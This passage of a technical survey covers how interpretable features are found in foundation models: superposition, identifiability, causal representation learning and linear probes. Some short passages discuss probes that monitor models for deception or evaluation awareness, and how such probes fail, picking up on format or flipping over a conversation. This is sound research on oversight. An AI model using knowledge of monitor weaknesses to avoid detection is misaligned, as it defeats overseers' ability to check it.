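# Recovering Invariant, Disentangled and Interpretable Representations from Trained Foundation Models, and Locating Them in Very Large Networks

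## What a latent representation is, and what "invariant", "disentangled" and "interpretable" require

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and then put to many uses. Most of the models studied in this field are transformers, the architecture of the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. As a transformer turns input text into a prediction, it computes long intermediate lists of numbers, which are its latent representation of the text. Training determines what the numbers stand for, and nobody decides this in advance. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, search the lists for parts that stand for something a person can name, such as the language of a sentence or whether a statement is true. They hope to use these parts to monitor a model, correct it, or find out how it arrives at its answers.

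To be useful in this way, the part should keep its meaning when circumstances change (invariance) and be separable from the other parts (disentanglement), and a person should be able to describe it correctly (interpretability). A representation can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

### One sentence through a transformer

Take the French question "Où est la gare ?" ("Where is the station?"). A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, pieces of roughly word size: here, say, the four words and the question mark. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table, the embedding. From then on each token position carries a running vector, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. A layer never overwrites the stream. It reads the stream, computes something and adds the result, in two steps:

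h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer and h″ the stream as it leaves. (The formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each component.)

The attention step, Attn, consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at the querying position. Heads therefore move information between tokens. In the example, a head at the question mark might give most of its weight to "Où" and so bring over the information that the sentence began with a question word.

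The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the size of the stream. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

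An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position for a given input. A site is a combination of layer, token position and component (such as the residual stream or a particular attention head) where one can look for a representation. The number of sites grows with model size and input length. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik et al., 2025) compares eleven models. The smallest, GPT-2, has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and the largest, Mistral Small 3, has 40 layers and 5,120 dimensions. For a five-token question, the larger model's residual stream alone produces 200 vectors, or about a million numbers.

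How much reason there is to expect a single coordinate of these vectors to be meaningful depends on the site. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no special reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to be meaningful. There is more reason to expect this of an MLP neuron, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

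### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the activations encode. Barez and colleagues use the term only when a structure in activation space predicts the presence of a concept and intervening on that structure changes the behaviour associated with the concept. In much of the literature, the first condition is enough.

The usual guess about the form of a feature is that it is a direction, a fixed vector φ. To read the feature, one takes the dot product of φ with the activation; to strengthen it, one adds a multiple of φ. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode many concepts in this way, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

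h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each α measures how strongly its feature is present. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give a vivid case from vision. They took one image of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both together, and ran each through an image-recognition transformer. The activations for the first two images, added together, came close to the activations for the third. Across ten such examples this held in the network's activations and not in the raw pixels, where adding two pictures produces a blur.

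*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 5 papers that used the phrase up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, and found that the phrase did not mean the same thing in all of them. In the strong version, every feature a network uses is a direction. Some language models provide counterexamples by arranging the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle, which takes two dimensions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformer language models, though directions approximate many features well over a useful range. No experiment can refute the weak version, that some features are directions, because a defender can always reply that the feature that failed the test was not one of them.

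Lee and colleagues therefore restate the hypothesis for one feature at a time. Fix a model, a site, a dataset D, a label y(x) for each input x, a measure of error ℓ and a tolerance ε. The site represents the feature linearly if some matrix W and offset b exist for which

average over D of ℓ(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε.

That can fail, and small changes in how the feature is defined determine whether it does. The best example is a small transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello, which Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. Linear probes (small classifiers trained on the activations) were right only 62 to 75% of the time when trained to distinguish black discs from white ones, but reached 99% when trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. The network represented the board linearly, but relative to whose turn it was.

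When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling, so a good score on a small dataset means little. Saglam and colleagues dropped two subject areas from their study for this reason. Even with enough examples, a low error shows only that the information is present at the site. Testing whether later layers use it requires an intervention.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

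A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers keep finding such neurons in vision and language models, and the best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more features than it has dimensions. If there are no more features than dimensions, the features can all lie at right angles to one another, so reading one picks up nothing from the rest. If there are more, some of their directions have to overlap, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains.

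When feature directions overlap, each active feature changes the readings of the others. If three features in a plane have directions 120 degrees apart and only the first is active, with strength 1, its own reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes these errors. If the first two are active together, however, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) supports this with experiments in which small networks had to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The sparser the features, the more of them the networks stored, though their directions were no longer at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with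 the number of neurons, even if each feature must remain readable by a linear map.

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons. This distinction affects how the features can be recovered. When features outnumber dimensions, no linear map can recover them all exactly, so the method has to exploit their sparsity, as sparse autoencoders do. If there are no more features than dimensions and the features are linearly independent, the right change of coordinates is enough.

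### The three demands

A representation is invariant if it keeps its meaning and its relation to behaviour when the context, language, model or training run changes. Researchers can test this by fixing a method for reading the feature in one setting and applying it unchanged in another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a classifier to separate factual from false answers to general-knowledge questions, using the activations at the word "Yes" or "No", and it separated them cleanly on held-out questions. They then preceded the questions with a short exchange in which the user declares an "opposite day". Within a few turns, the classifier scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

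Perhaps the classifier had learned to detect the answer that suited the situation instead of the true one. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training set and refitted it. During a long role-play about machine consciousness, the new direction stayed stable for general questions but still flipped for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. So a direction can be easy to read and name without being invariant.

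The requirement needs more care when comparing two models or two training runs, because their coordinates have no common meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a claim of sameness is incomplete until it states which transformations count as mere changes of description. Rotations and uniform scalings preserve angles, so a claim that two features lie at right angles is meaningful under them. Arbitrary invertible linear maps do not generally preserve angles, but they do preserve whether points lie on a line and how many dimensions a subspace has. Sometimes the architecture constrains which transformations to allow. In plain dot-product attention, multiplying a head's queries by any invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose leaves the model's output unchanged. The angle between two query vectors therefore depends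 on an arbitrary choice of parameters and gives no information about the function the model computes.

Disentanglement means that one can read or change one factor independently of the others. Reading and changing need separate tests. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area and examined the features that sparse autoencoders found in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The features looked well separated when measured by correlation, since most predicted a single concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues then amplified the best feature for each concept and divided the change in that concept by the summed change in all the others. For one common type of autoencoder, the ratio averaged 0.29 in Pythia and 0.25 in Gemma, so the unintended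 effects together were roughly three to four times as large as the intended one. For the best type, the ratios were 0.84 and 0.45. The effects of amplifying two features at once were almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interaction between features did not explain the unintended changes.

A representation is interpretable if it has a description that predicts its activations on inputs that were not used to write the description. A label that fits the twenty strongest examples but fails on the next thousand sentences does not meet this requirement. Interpretability is also independent of invariance and disentanglement. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts for which people have no word. A direction for such a concept could be invariant and disentangled even if nobody could describe it.

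### Two features, two neurons and a rotation

What a layer contains can differ from what its individual neurons represent, as a small example shows. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, "French" and "question", each either 0 or 1. With one neuron per feature, a French statement would be (1, 0) and an English question (0, 1). Now suppose we rotate the representation by 45 degrees.

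| Text | French | Question | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French statement | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| English question | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| French question | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

The layer still holds all the information about both features. Up to rounding, 0.71 × neuron 1 + 0.71 × neuron 2 recovers "French" in every row, and −0.71 × neuron 1 + 0.71 × neuron 2 recovers "question". One can also edit the features separately. For example, adding (−0.71, 0.71) turns a French statement into a French question without changing the reading for "French". The two features are therefore perfectly disentangled as directions.

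Each neuron, by contrast, mixes the two features. Neuron 2 gives the same 0.71 for a French statement and an English question. Neuron 1 outputs zero both for an English statement, which has neither feature, and for "Où est la gare ?", which has both. Raising neuron 2 by hand makes the text both more French and more like a question. Both neurons are polysemantic even without superposition, which is absent here because two features fit into two dimensions. The compound description "French plus question" would still predict neuron 2 without error, so the prediction test for interpretability should also require that a description name only one thing.

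*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) was an early test, in image classifiers, of whether real networks align their features with their neurons. It assembled images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit (the counterpart of a neuron), it compared the image regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5% with the regions people had labelled. The score was intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, and a unit counted as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04. This threshold is low, but human raters accepted 71% of the resulting labels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a classic vision network, compared with 91% of labels that people had written.

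Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and it fell gradually as the rotation increased. The network's discriminative power was unchanged, because the next layer can undo the rotation. Training had therefore made the individual units in this layer more meaningful than random combinations of them, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. This was shown only for the labelled concepts, since a unit that tracks something outside the list counts as uninterpretable. The result does not carry over to the residual stream, where no coordinate is privileged and one has to look for directions instead. Researchers disagree about whether it holds for the MLP neurons of language models.

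These distinctions set the order of the work. The first step is to search the activations, either for a concept known in advance or for whatever they contain. The second is to repeat the search with a different random seed or a new sample of data, because a direction that does not reappear may be an artifact of the method. The third is to intervene on the representation, to test whether the model uses it and whether changing it affects anything else. The last step, worthwhile only after the others, is to test whether the result holds in other contexts, languages and models. The Gemma classifier, for example, worked on held-out questions but failed after a few turns of conversation.

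## What can be recovered in principle

Identifiability theory is the study of which properties of a trained representation follow from the data and the training objective, and which are accidents of one training run. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the problem.

Let f and f′ be the functions that two training runs produce, each taking an input x to a vector, and suppose both runs reached the lowest possible loss on unlimited data. The representation is statistically identifiable if, for any two such runs, some transformation h from an agreed class gives

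|f(x) − h(f′(x))| ≤ ε for almost every input x.

The class contains the differences one is willing to ignore, such as rotations or all invertible linear maps, and ε is the tolerated error. Structural identifiability compares the representation with the factors u(x) that generated the data:

|h(f(x)) − u(x)| ≤ ε.

A representation can be consistent without being correct. For example, every run of a language model might produce the same direction, but that direction might mix "French" with "formal". Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make much the same distinction between relative and absolute identifiability.

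### Why data alone cannot pick the axes

Suppose two independent factors, the size and the brightness of an object, generate a set of images, and each follows a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Now define two mixtures:

a = (size + brightness)/√2 and b = (size − brightness)/√2.

Like size and brightness, the rotated variables a and b are independent and standard normal. A scatter plot of size against brightness is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. An explanation of the images in terms of a and b therefore fits exactly as well as one in terms of size and brightness, and collecting more images does not help to tell them apart.

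Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, give the general form for linear factor analysis, where the data are x = Bz + noise for a matrix B and factors z. For any rotation matrix P,

Bz = (BP)(Pᵀz),

and the rotated factors Pᵀz have the same distribution as z. Infinitely many matrices fit equally well.

The argument fails if the factors are not Gaussian. Two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond. The new coordinates are not independent, because the vertical coordinate must be zero at the diamond's left and right corners. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible.

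This form of ICA requires the factors to mix linearly. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that if the mixing can be arbitrarily nonlinear, the rotation problem also occurs for every distribution of independent factors that has a density. For two or more such factors z, there are infinitely many invertible functions F for which F(z) has the same distribution as z, even though every coordinate of F(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

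The proof builds F in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its cumulative probability, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform value into the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the result with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. The distribution does not change, because it is now Gaussian.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

If two factors are already uniform and have the values (0.84, 0.50), step 2 maps them to about (1, 0), a 45-degree rotation gives (0.71, 0.71), and mapping back gives (0.76, 0.76). The same procedure leaves (0.50, 0.50) unchanged, so raising only the first factor from 0.50 to 0.84 moves both new coordinates from 0.50 to 0.76.

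F(z) can generate the same data as z with a different decoder, so a method that uses only the data cannot identify which set of factors is the true one. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to F(z).

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 small image models, using six methods designed to produce disentangled representations, six settings of each method, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. They also found no way to recognise the good runs without labels. Settings chosen with labels on one dataset, then applied to a different dataset and metric, did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials.

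### What settles the axes

The theorem covers every possible way of generating data, but real data may come from a much narrower class. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes this point and adds that some models may naturally arrive at the solution with the true factors. This is not guaranteed, however, and the theory is more useful where it specifies what extra information would be enough to recover those factors.

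Labels are the obvious kind. Datasets from several environments can also help, if something has changed the distribution of some factors but not others between them. In the example above, if only the brightness distribution shifted in a second set of images, the distributions of both a and b would change, but the distribution of only one original factor would. Biologists can produce such datasets by intervention. Moran and Aragam describe experiments that use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt one gene at a time and then measure the expression of all genes in single cells.

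Sparsity can also fix the axes. If each factor has at least two "anchor features", observed variables that depend only on that factor, then a rotation would destroy the pattern of zeros in B, so the axes are fixed. In text, an anchor might be a word that occurs only when one topic is present. The same intuition motivates sparse autoencoders, though whether their features are unique is a separate question.

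### What next-token prediction determines

Language models are trained to predict, and prediction turns out to constrain the representation a good deal. The last step of a language model has the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the final vector for the text x, g(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that two models of this form with equal output distributions have the same f up to an invertible linear map.

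The derivation is short. Pick a reference token y₀ and take the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. The sum cancels:

log p(yᵢ|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(yᵢ) − g(y₀)).

If a second model (f′, g′) assigns the same probabilities, its right-hand side must have the same value:

f(x)·(g(yᵢ) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(yᵢ) − g′(y₀)).

This is one linear equation about f(x). Let M be the dimension of f(x), and choose M tokens whose difference vectors g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. Put these vectors into the columns of a matrix L, and those of the second model into L′. Then

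Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = A f′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The matrix A is the same for every text, and it is invertible if the vectors f(x) also span the whole space. The two spanning requirements together form the "diversity condition", which needs at least M + 1 tokens. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes this condition as easy to satisfy, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions.

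Linear readouts therefore carry over. If a probe w·f(x) + b detects French in one model, then (Aᵀw)·f′(x) + b gives exactly the same values in the other. Edits also carry over, but by a different rule. Adding a vector φ to f(x) corresponds to adding A⁻¹φ to f′(x).

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) dropped the diversity condition and the requirement that both models have the same number of dimensions. Equal outputs then guarantee a linear relation only between the parts of the two representations that affect the predictions. The rest of f(x) can differ between the models in any way, so a concept that a probe reads from it may have no linear counterpart in the other model.

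They also showed that some familiar linear patterns are properties of the model's predictions. In many models, the difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Considering only the components that affect predictions, the differences are parallel exactly when the log-ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is the same multiple of the log-ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest" in every context. The tokens don't have to be meaningful, so four random strings could have the same relation, though the relation is interesting because of the regularity of human text.

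### Angles and concepts stay undetermined

Two models can make identical predictions even if every angle between vectors in one model differs from the corresponding angle in the other. For example, suppose the final vectors have two dimensions and there are three tokens, with y₀ at the origin.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Text 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Token y₁ | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
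| Token y₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In both models, text 1 has a dot product of 1 with y₁ and 0 with y₂, and text 2 has the reverse, so the models make identical predictions. But the cosine similarity between the two text vectors is 0 in model 1, where they are at right angles, and 0.71 in model 2, where they are 45 degrees apart.

One response is to choose an inner product that suits the problem. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a "causal inner product" for language models, under which concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, should be orthogonal. Their practical version for two unembedding directions u and v is

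⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. If a linear map changes all the unembeddings, Σ changes with them and the result stays the same. The ambiguity in the theorem thus has no effect on angles measured in this way. The inner product also links the directions used for reading a concept to those used for changing it, which the ordinary dot product does not do.

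This makes angles reproducible but not necessarily correct. Weighting common words more heavily in the covariance matrix would give another inner product that is also unaffected by linear maps but produces different angles. Only the assumption about which concepts should be orthogonal can justify choosing Σ. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, note that Park and colleagues define concepts through pairs of words that differ in one respect, without guaranteeing that these concepts can be recovered from data.

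The theorem also doesn't identify which directions represent concepts, because every direction in one model has a counterpart in the other, including the millions that mean nothing to anyone.

### When the outputs are only nearly equal

Real training runs do not produce identical distributions, and Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why even ideal optimisation might not. The number of dimensions limits which distributions a model can express, and a softmax gives every text a probability above zero, including the many that never occur. Nielsen and colleagues proved that models with nearly equal predictions can still have very different representations.

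Their construction can be illustrated with an image classifier that has four classes and a two-dimensional representation. In the first model, images of cats, dogs, trucks and planes form clusters to the north, east, south and west, and the unembedding of each class points at its cluster. The second model swaps trucks and dogs, so that cats are opposite dogs instead of trucks. As all the unembedding vectors get longer, the probability that each model assigns to the right class approaches 1, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions (the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are) goes to zero, but the clusters stay in place. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because a linear map always sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors.

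The divergence weights each outcome by its probability. If a model assigns nearly all its probability to "cat", the ratio between the probabilities of "truck" and "plane" barely affects the divergence, yet the derivation of f = A f′ uses such ratios. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between real classifiers that performed about equally well after training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They defined a distance based on the variance of log-probability ratios and proved that models close in this distance have similar representations. On synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure.

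Recovery may work better for language models than for classifiers, because a text can usually continue in several ways and the training loss depends on getting the relative probabilities of these continuations right. However, most of the vocabulary is very improbable after any given text.

The measurements are moderately encouraging. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were more linearly related to each other than three earlier layers were. In small image models, similarity between training runs rose with the amount of data and with width, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 hidden units. Nelson and colleagues aligned the representations of two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured the average remaining error as a fraction of the diameter of the cloud of representations. The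 error was 0.219 when they only reordered the coordinates, 0.150 with the best rotation and uniform scaling, and 0.131 with the best linear map.

They call this excellent linear alignment, which seems generous for an error still 60% as large as the one from reordering. Perhaps more interesting, a rotation has nearly as low an error (0.150) as the general invertible linear map the theorem allows (0.131), so training seems to preserve angles better than equal predictions alone require.

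### Intermediate layers

The softmax argument applies only to the last layer, and most of the features that interpretability researchers want are in earlier ones. Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to these. Split the network at some layer into a first part f, which produces the representation, and a second part, which turns it into the output. Suppose the data determine the output, and the second part stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then two training runs give the same representation up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

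ε = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ,

where c and Δ do not depend on the model. If L = 0, the later layers preserve distances perfectly and the error vanishes. The bound loosens quickly, though. The square root is 0.14 for a distortion of 1%, 0.46 for 10% and 1.73 for 100%.

L is hard to know for a real transformer, and Nelson and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They point to earlier research in which common regularisation techniques push networks towards preserving distances. Language models may not preserve them, because later layers that discard information bring different activations close together, which the condition limits. A model may well represent something in the middle of the network that makes no difference to the next token, and we could conclude little about it from the guarantee. The Pythia comparison does not resolve this doubt, because it tested the linear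 result for the last layer.

If a representation is known only up to a rotation, its axes are still undetermined. ICA addresses this by picking a particular rotation after whitening, which rescales the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Nelson and colleagues prove that this makes near-identifiable representations agree up to the order and sign of the coordinates, if ICA converges. In the Pythia pair, ICA achieved 25% of the error reduction achieved by the best rotation found by matching the two models' outputs input by input. For masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of an image, it achieved nearly 60%.

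Getting from consistent to correct representations requires further assuming that the true factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the process that turns factors into data nearly preserves distances, and that the model reconstructs its input perfectly. The recipe was tested on OpenPhenom, a large model of microscope images of cells, where differences between laboratory plates tend to obscure the biological effects. A classifier had to detect, on plates it had not seen, whether a gene had been disrupted. For the gene EIF3H, its score (area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.682 to 0.724 with whitening and to 0.749 with ICA. A random rotation after whitening gave 0.725, so ICA's choice of axes helped. The gains over whitening were modest, from 0.004 to 0.025 across all six genes, and whitening alone had contributed more.

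### Recovering a few concepts instead of all factors

Causal representation learning tries to recover the factors behind the data and the causal relations between them. Much of this research builds new models with the desired structure. For example, *Intervening to learn and compose causally disentangled representations* (Markham, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) adds a module to an existing architecture that learns separate concepts, either from the start or by fine-tuning a trained model. Someone who wants to understand a model as it is cannot retrain it, and cannot hope to list every factor behind human language.

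Rajendran and colleagues therefore aim lower. They assume that data come from latent variables Z through some invertible and possibly very nonlinear function, and define a concept as a linear map A on Z. The inputs that share a value b of the concept satisfy

AZ = b,

which describes an affine subspace, such as a line or a plane that need not pass through the origin. If the concept is redness, A is a single row a, and all images with redness b lie on the flat surface a·Z = b.

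The data consist of one general dataset and several filtered ones, each selected for a value of some concept. The filter may be noisy, so an input with latent variables Z enters the filtered dataset with a weight q(b − a·Z), where q is a symmetric noise density. Under further mild assumptions, n one-dimensional concepts can be recovered from n + 2 such datasets, up to order, scale and a shift. Earlier guarantees mostly required as many datasets as Z has dimensions. For ten concepts in a latent space of 5,120 dimensions, this reduces the number of datasets needed from 5,120 to 12.

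The theorem allows concepts to be correlated, because it places almost no restriction on the general distribution of Z. Its weak point is the filter, which must select only on the concept. People who collect truthful statements may well end up with statements that are also more formal or more recent, and the theorem would then apply to that mixture of properties. Rajendran and colleagues also used their framework to extend a technique for making the language model LLaMA more truthful. The original technique adds a single vector to the activations, and they replaced that vector with a matrix. In preliminary experiments, performance improved on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These experiments assumed that the model represents truth linearly.

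### Letting the model's behaviour choose the concepts

A filtered dataset requires someone to name the concept in advance. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) proposed starting from the model's behaviour instead. Its running example is a language model that reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, whatever their gender. For occupations in between, it answers yes more often for men. Sorting the biographies by the probability of "yes" gives four classes: high-income occupations, men in middle-income occupations, women in middle-income occupations, and low-income occupations. The aim is to discover from the activations that occupation and gender account for these classes.

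The method makes two assumptions:

- The probability of behaviour class c depends on the concepts z through a softmax, p(c|z) ∝ exp(w_c·z).
- For every concept there is some pair of classes such that changing this concept alone can turn one behaviour into the other, while changing any other single concept cannot.

In the example, gender separates the two middle classes and occupation separates the high class from the low one. The assumption would fail if two concepts always had to change together.

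Training follows the assumptions closely. A small network compresses the model's final-layer activations into a few coordinates, and a softmax predicts the behaviour class from them. This step alone recovers the concepts up to a linear map and a shift, much as in the derivation for language models. A second loss term is meant to align each coordinate with a single concept. For each pair of classes, the method picks a candidate shift along one coordinate, and the loss is lower if the shift moves some sampled member of one class onto a sampled member of the other. Together, the shifts must cover all coordinates. Goyal and colleagues prove that the method then recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

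They tested this on synthetic data with two or three factors drawn from normal distributions, where the axes cannot be recovered from the data alone. With two factors and the most complicated mixing function, the method scored 0.90 for disentanglement, where 1 means that each coordinate captures at most one factor. Two baselines without the second loss term scored 0.00 and 0.02, even though their coordinates contained all the information about the factors. With three factors, the method scored 0.89 and the baselines scored 0.51 and 0.54.

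These data satisfied the second assumption by design. Goyal and colleagues also report success with real biographies and simulated answers. They then apply the method to refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, sorting prompts by the probability that the model refuses. Nobody knows the true concepts behind these refusals, and they acknowledge that the assumption cannot be verified in this case. The researcher must also choose the number of coordinates, and they used two for refusal.

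### Correlated concepts and superposition

ICA and many other methods for recovering the true factors assume that the factors are independent, but the concepts in a text are not. A passage about Rome is more likely to mention Italy, and a legal text is more likely to be formal. Song, Sun and colleagues allow for this dependence in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*. In their model, the activations at each token are a linear mixture of concepts, x = Az, and each concept depends linearly on concepts at earlier tokens, other concepts at the same token, and its own noise term. Only the noise terms have to be independent, and at most one of them may be Gaussian.

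If concepts at the same token can influence one another freely, however, A is determined only up to an arbitrary invertible matrix, which is no better than the softmax result. To recover single concepts, Song and colleagues have to assume a form of sparsity in which each concept that influences others at the same token influences at least one that no other concept influences. If the concepts instead fall into separate groups, with influences only inside a group, one can recover the groups but not necessarily their members.

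Scale is a further obstacle. According to Song and colleagues, earlier causal methods require so much computation that they can handle only dozens or hundreds of concepts, while a language model needs thousands or tens of thousands. Their linear version needs much less computation, but its proof requires A to have full column rank, so the number of concepts cannot exceed the number of activation dimensions. Under superposition it does, so the guarantee does not apply.

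## Finding a known concept with labelled examples

Labelled examples of a concept we can already name can identify a direction that the activations alone do not determine. The standard tool is the probe, which is trained to predict the label from the activations while the model stays unchanged. Probes became popular in the late 2010s, when researchers used them to test whether language models encode grammar. They now also monitor models for deception and sabotage, using little compute.

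### From texts to recorded activations

The first step is to collect texts with and without the concept. Ideally the two sets differ in nothing else, though this is hard to achieve. For example, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use by training a probe on Llama-3.1-8B. As had become usual, benchmark questions served as the tests and messages from chat users as the ordinary use. The two sets had matching lengths, and the probe recognised 98.8% of the benchmark questions. A language model then rewrote some of the user messages as multiple-choice questions and word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of these as tests, so it had mostly learned the layout. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect.

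The remedy is to add the missing combinations to the training data. Devbunova added user messages in benchmark format and test items in conversational form, so that format no longer predicted the label, and the error rate on reformatted messages fell to 7.2%. This is a large improvement, but the new probe may partly detect a particular dialogue dataset, because all the conversational test items in both training and testing came from it.

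Adding negated statements to the training data is another way to break a correlation. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction in the LLaMA-2 models, using statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." The 70-billion-parameter model tended to assign higher probability to the true statements, with a correlation of 0.85 between truth and log-probability. For the same kind of statement with "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63. A probe trained on both kinds cannot use probability as a substitute for truth, and such probes generalised better.

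The next choice is where in the text to take the activations. Each token's activations carry information only about the text up to that point, so the last token is a common choice. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop at the end of each statement. When they used the final word instead, the main differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed their own cluster. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the last token worked better than taking the maximum over all tokens, for two concepts in three models. But in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the last token gave near-chance results in all but the first few layers of one model, Nemotron3-49B, while the other five models showed a clear signal from the middle layers on.

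Another option is to average over tokens, but this dilutes a concept that appears at only a few of them. The same rule for choosing tokens should apply in training and in use. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) built its direction from the answer tokens but averaged the scores over the prompt tokens, and it warns that the sign of such a score does not reliably show which class a text belongs to.

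One then runs the model on every text, saves the vectors (usually at several layers), and sets some of the texts aside for evaluation before fitting anything. A random split often makes the evaluation too easy, because near-copies of training texts can end up in the evaluation set. Holding out whole topics or types of scenario is safer.

### Two ways to fit the direction

Let μ₁ be the average activation of the examples with the concept, and μ₀ the average of those without it. The difference-of-means direction is

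v = μ₁ − μ₀.

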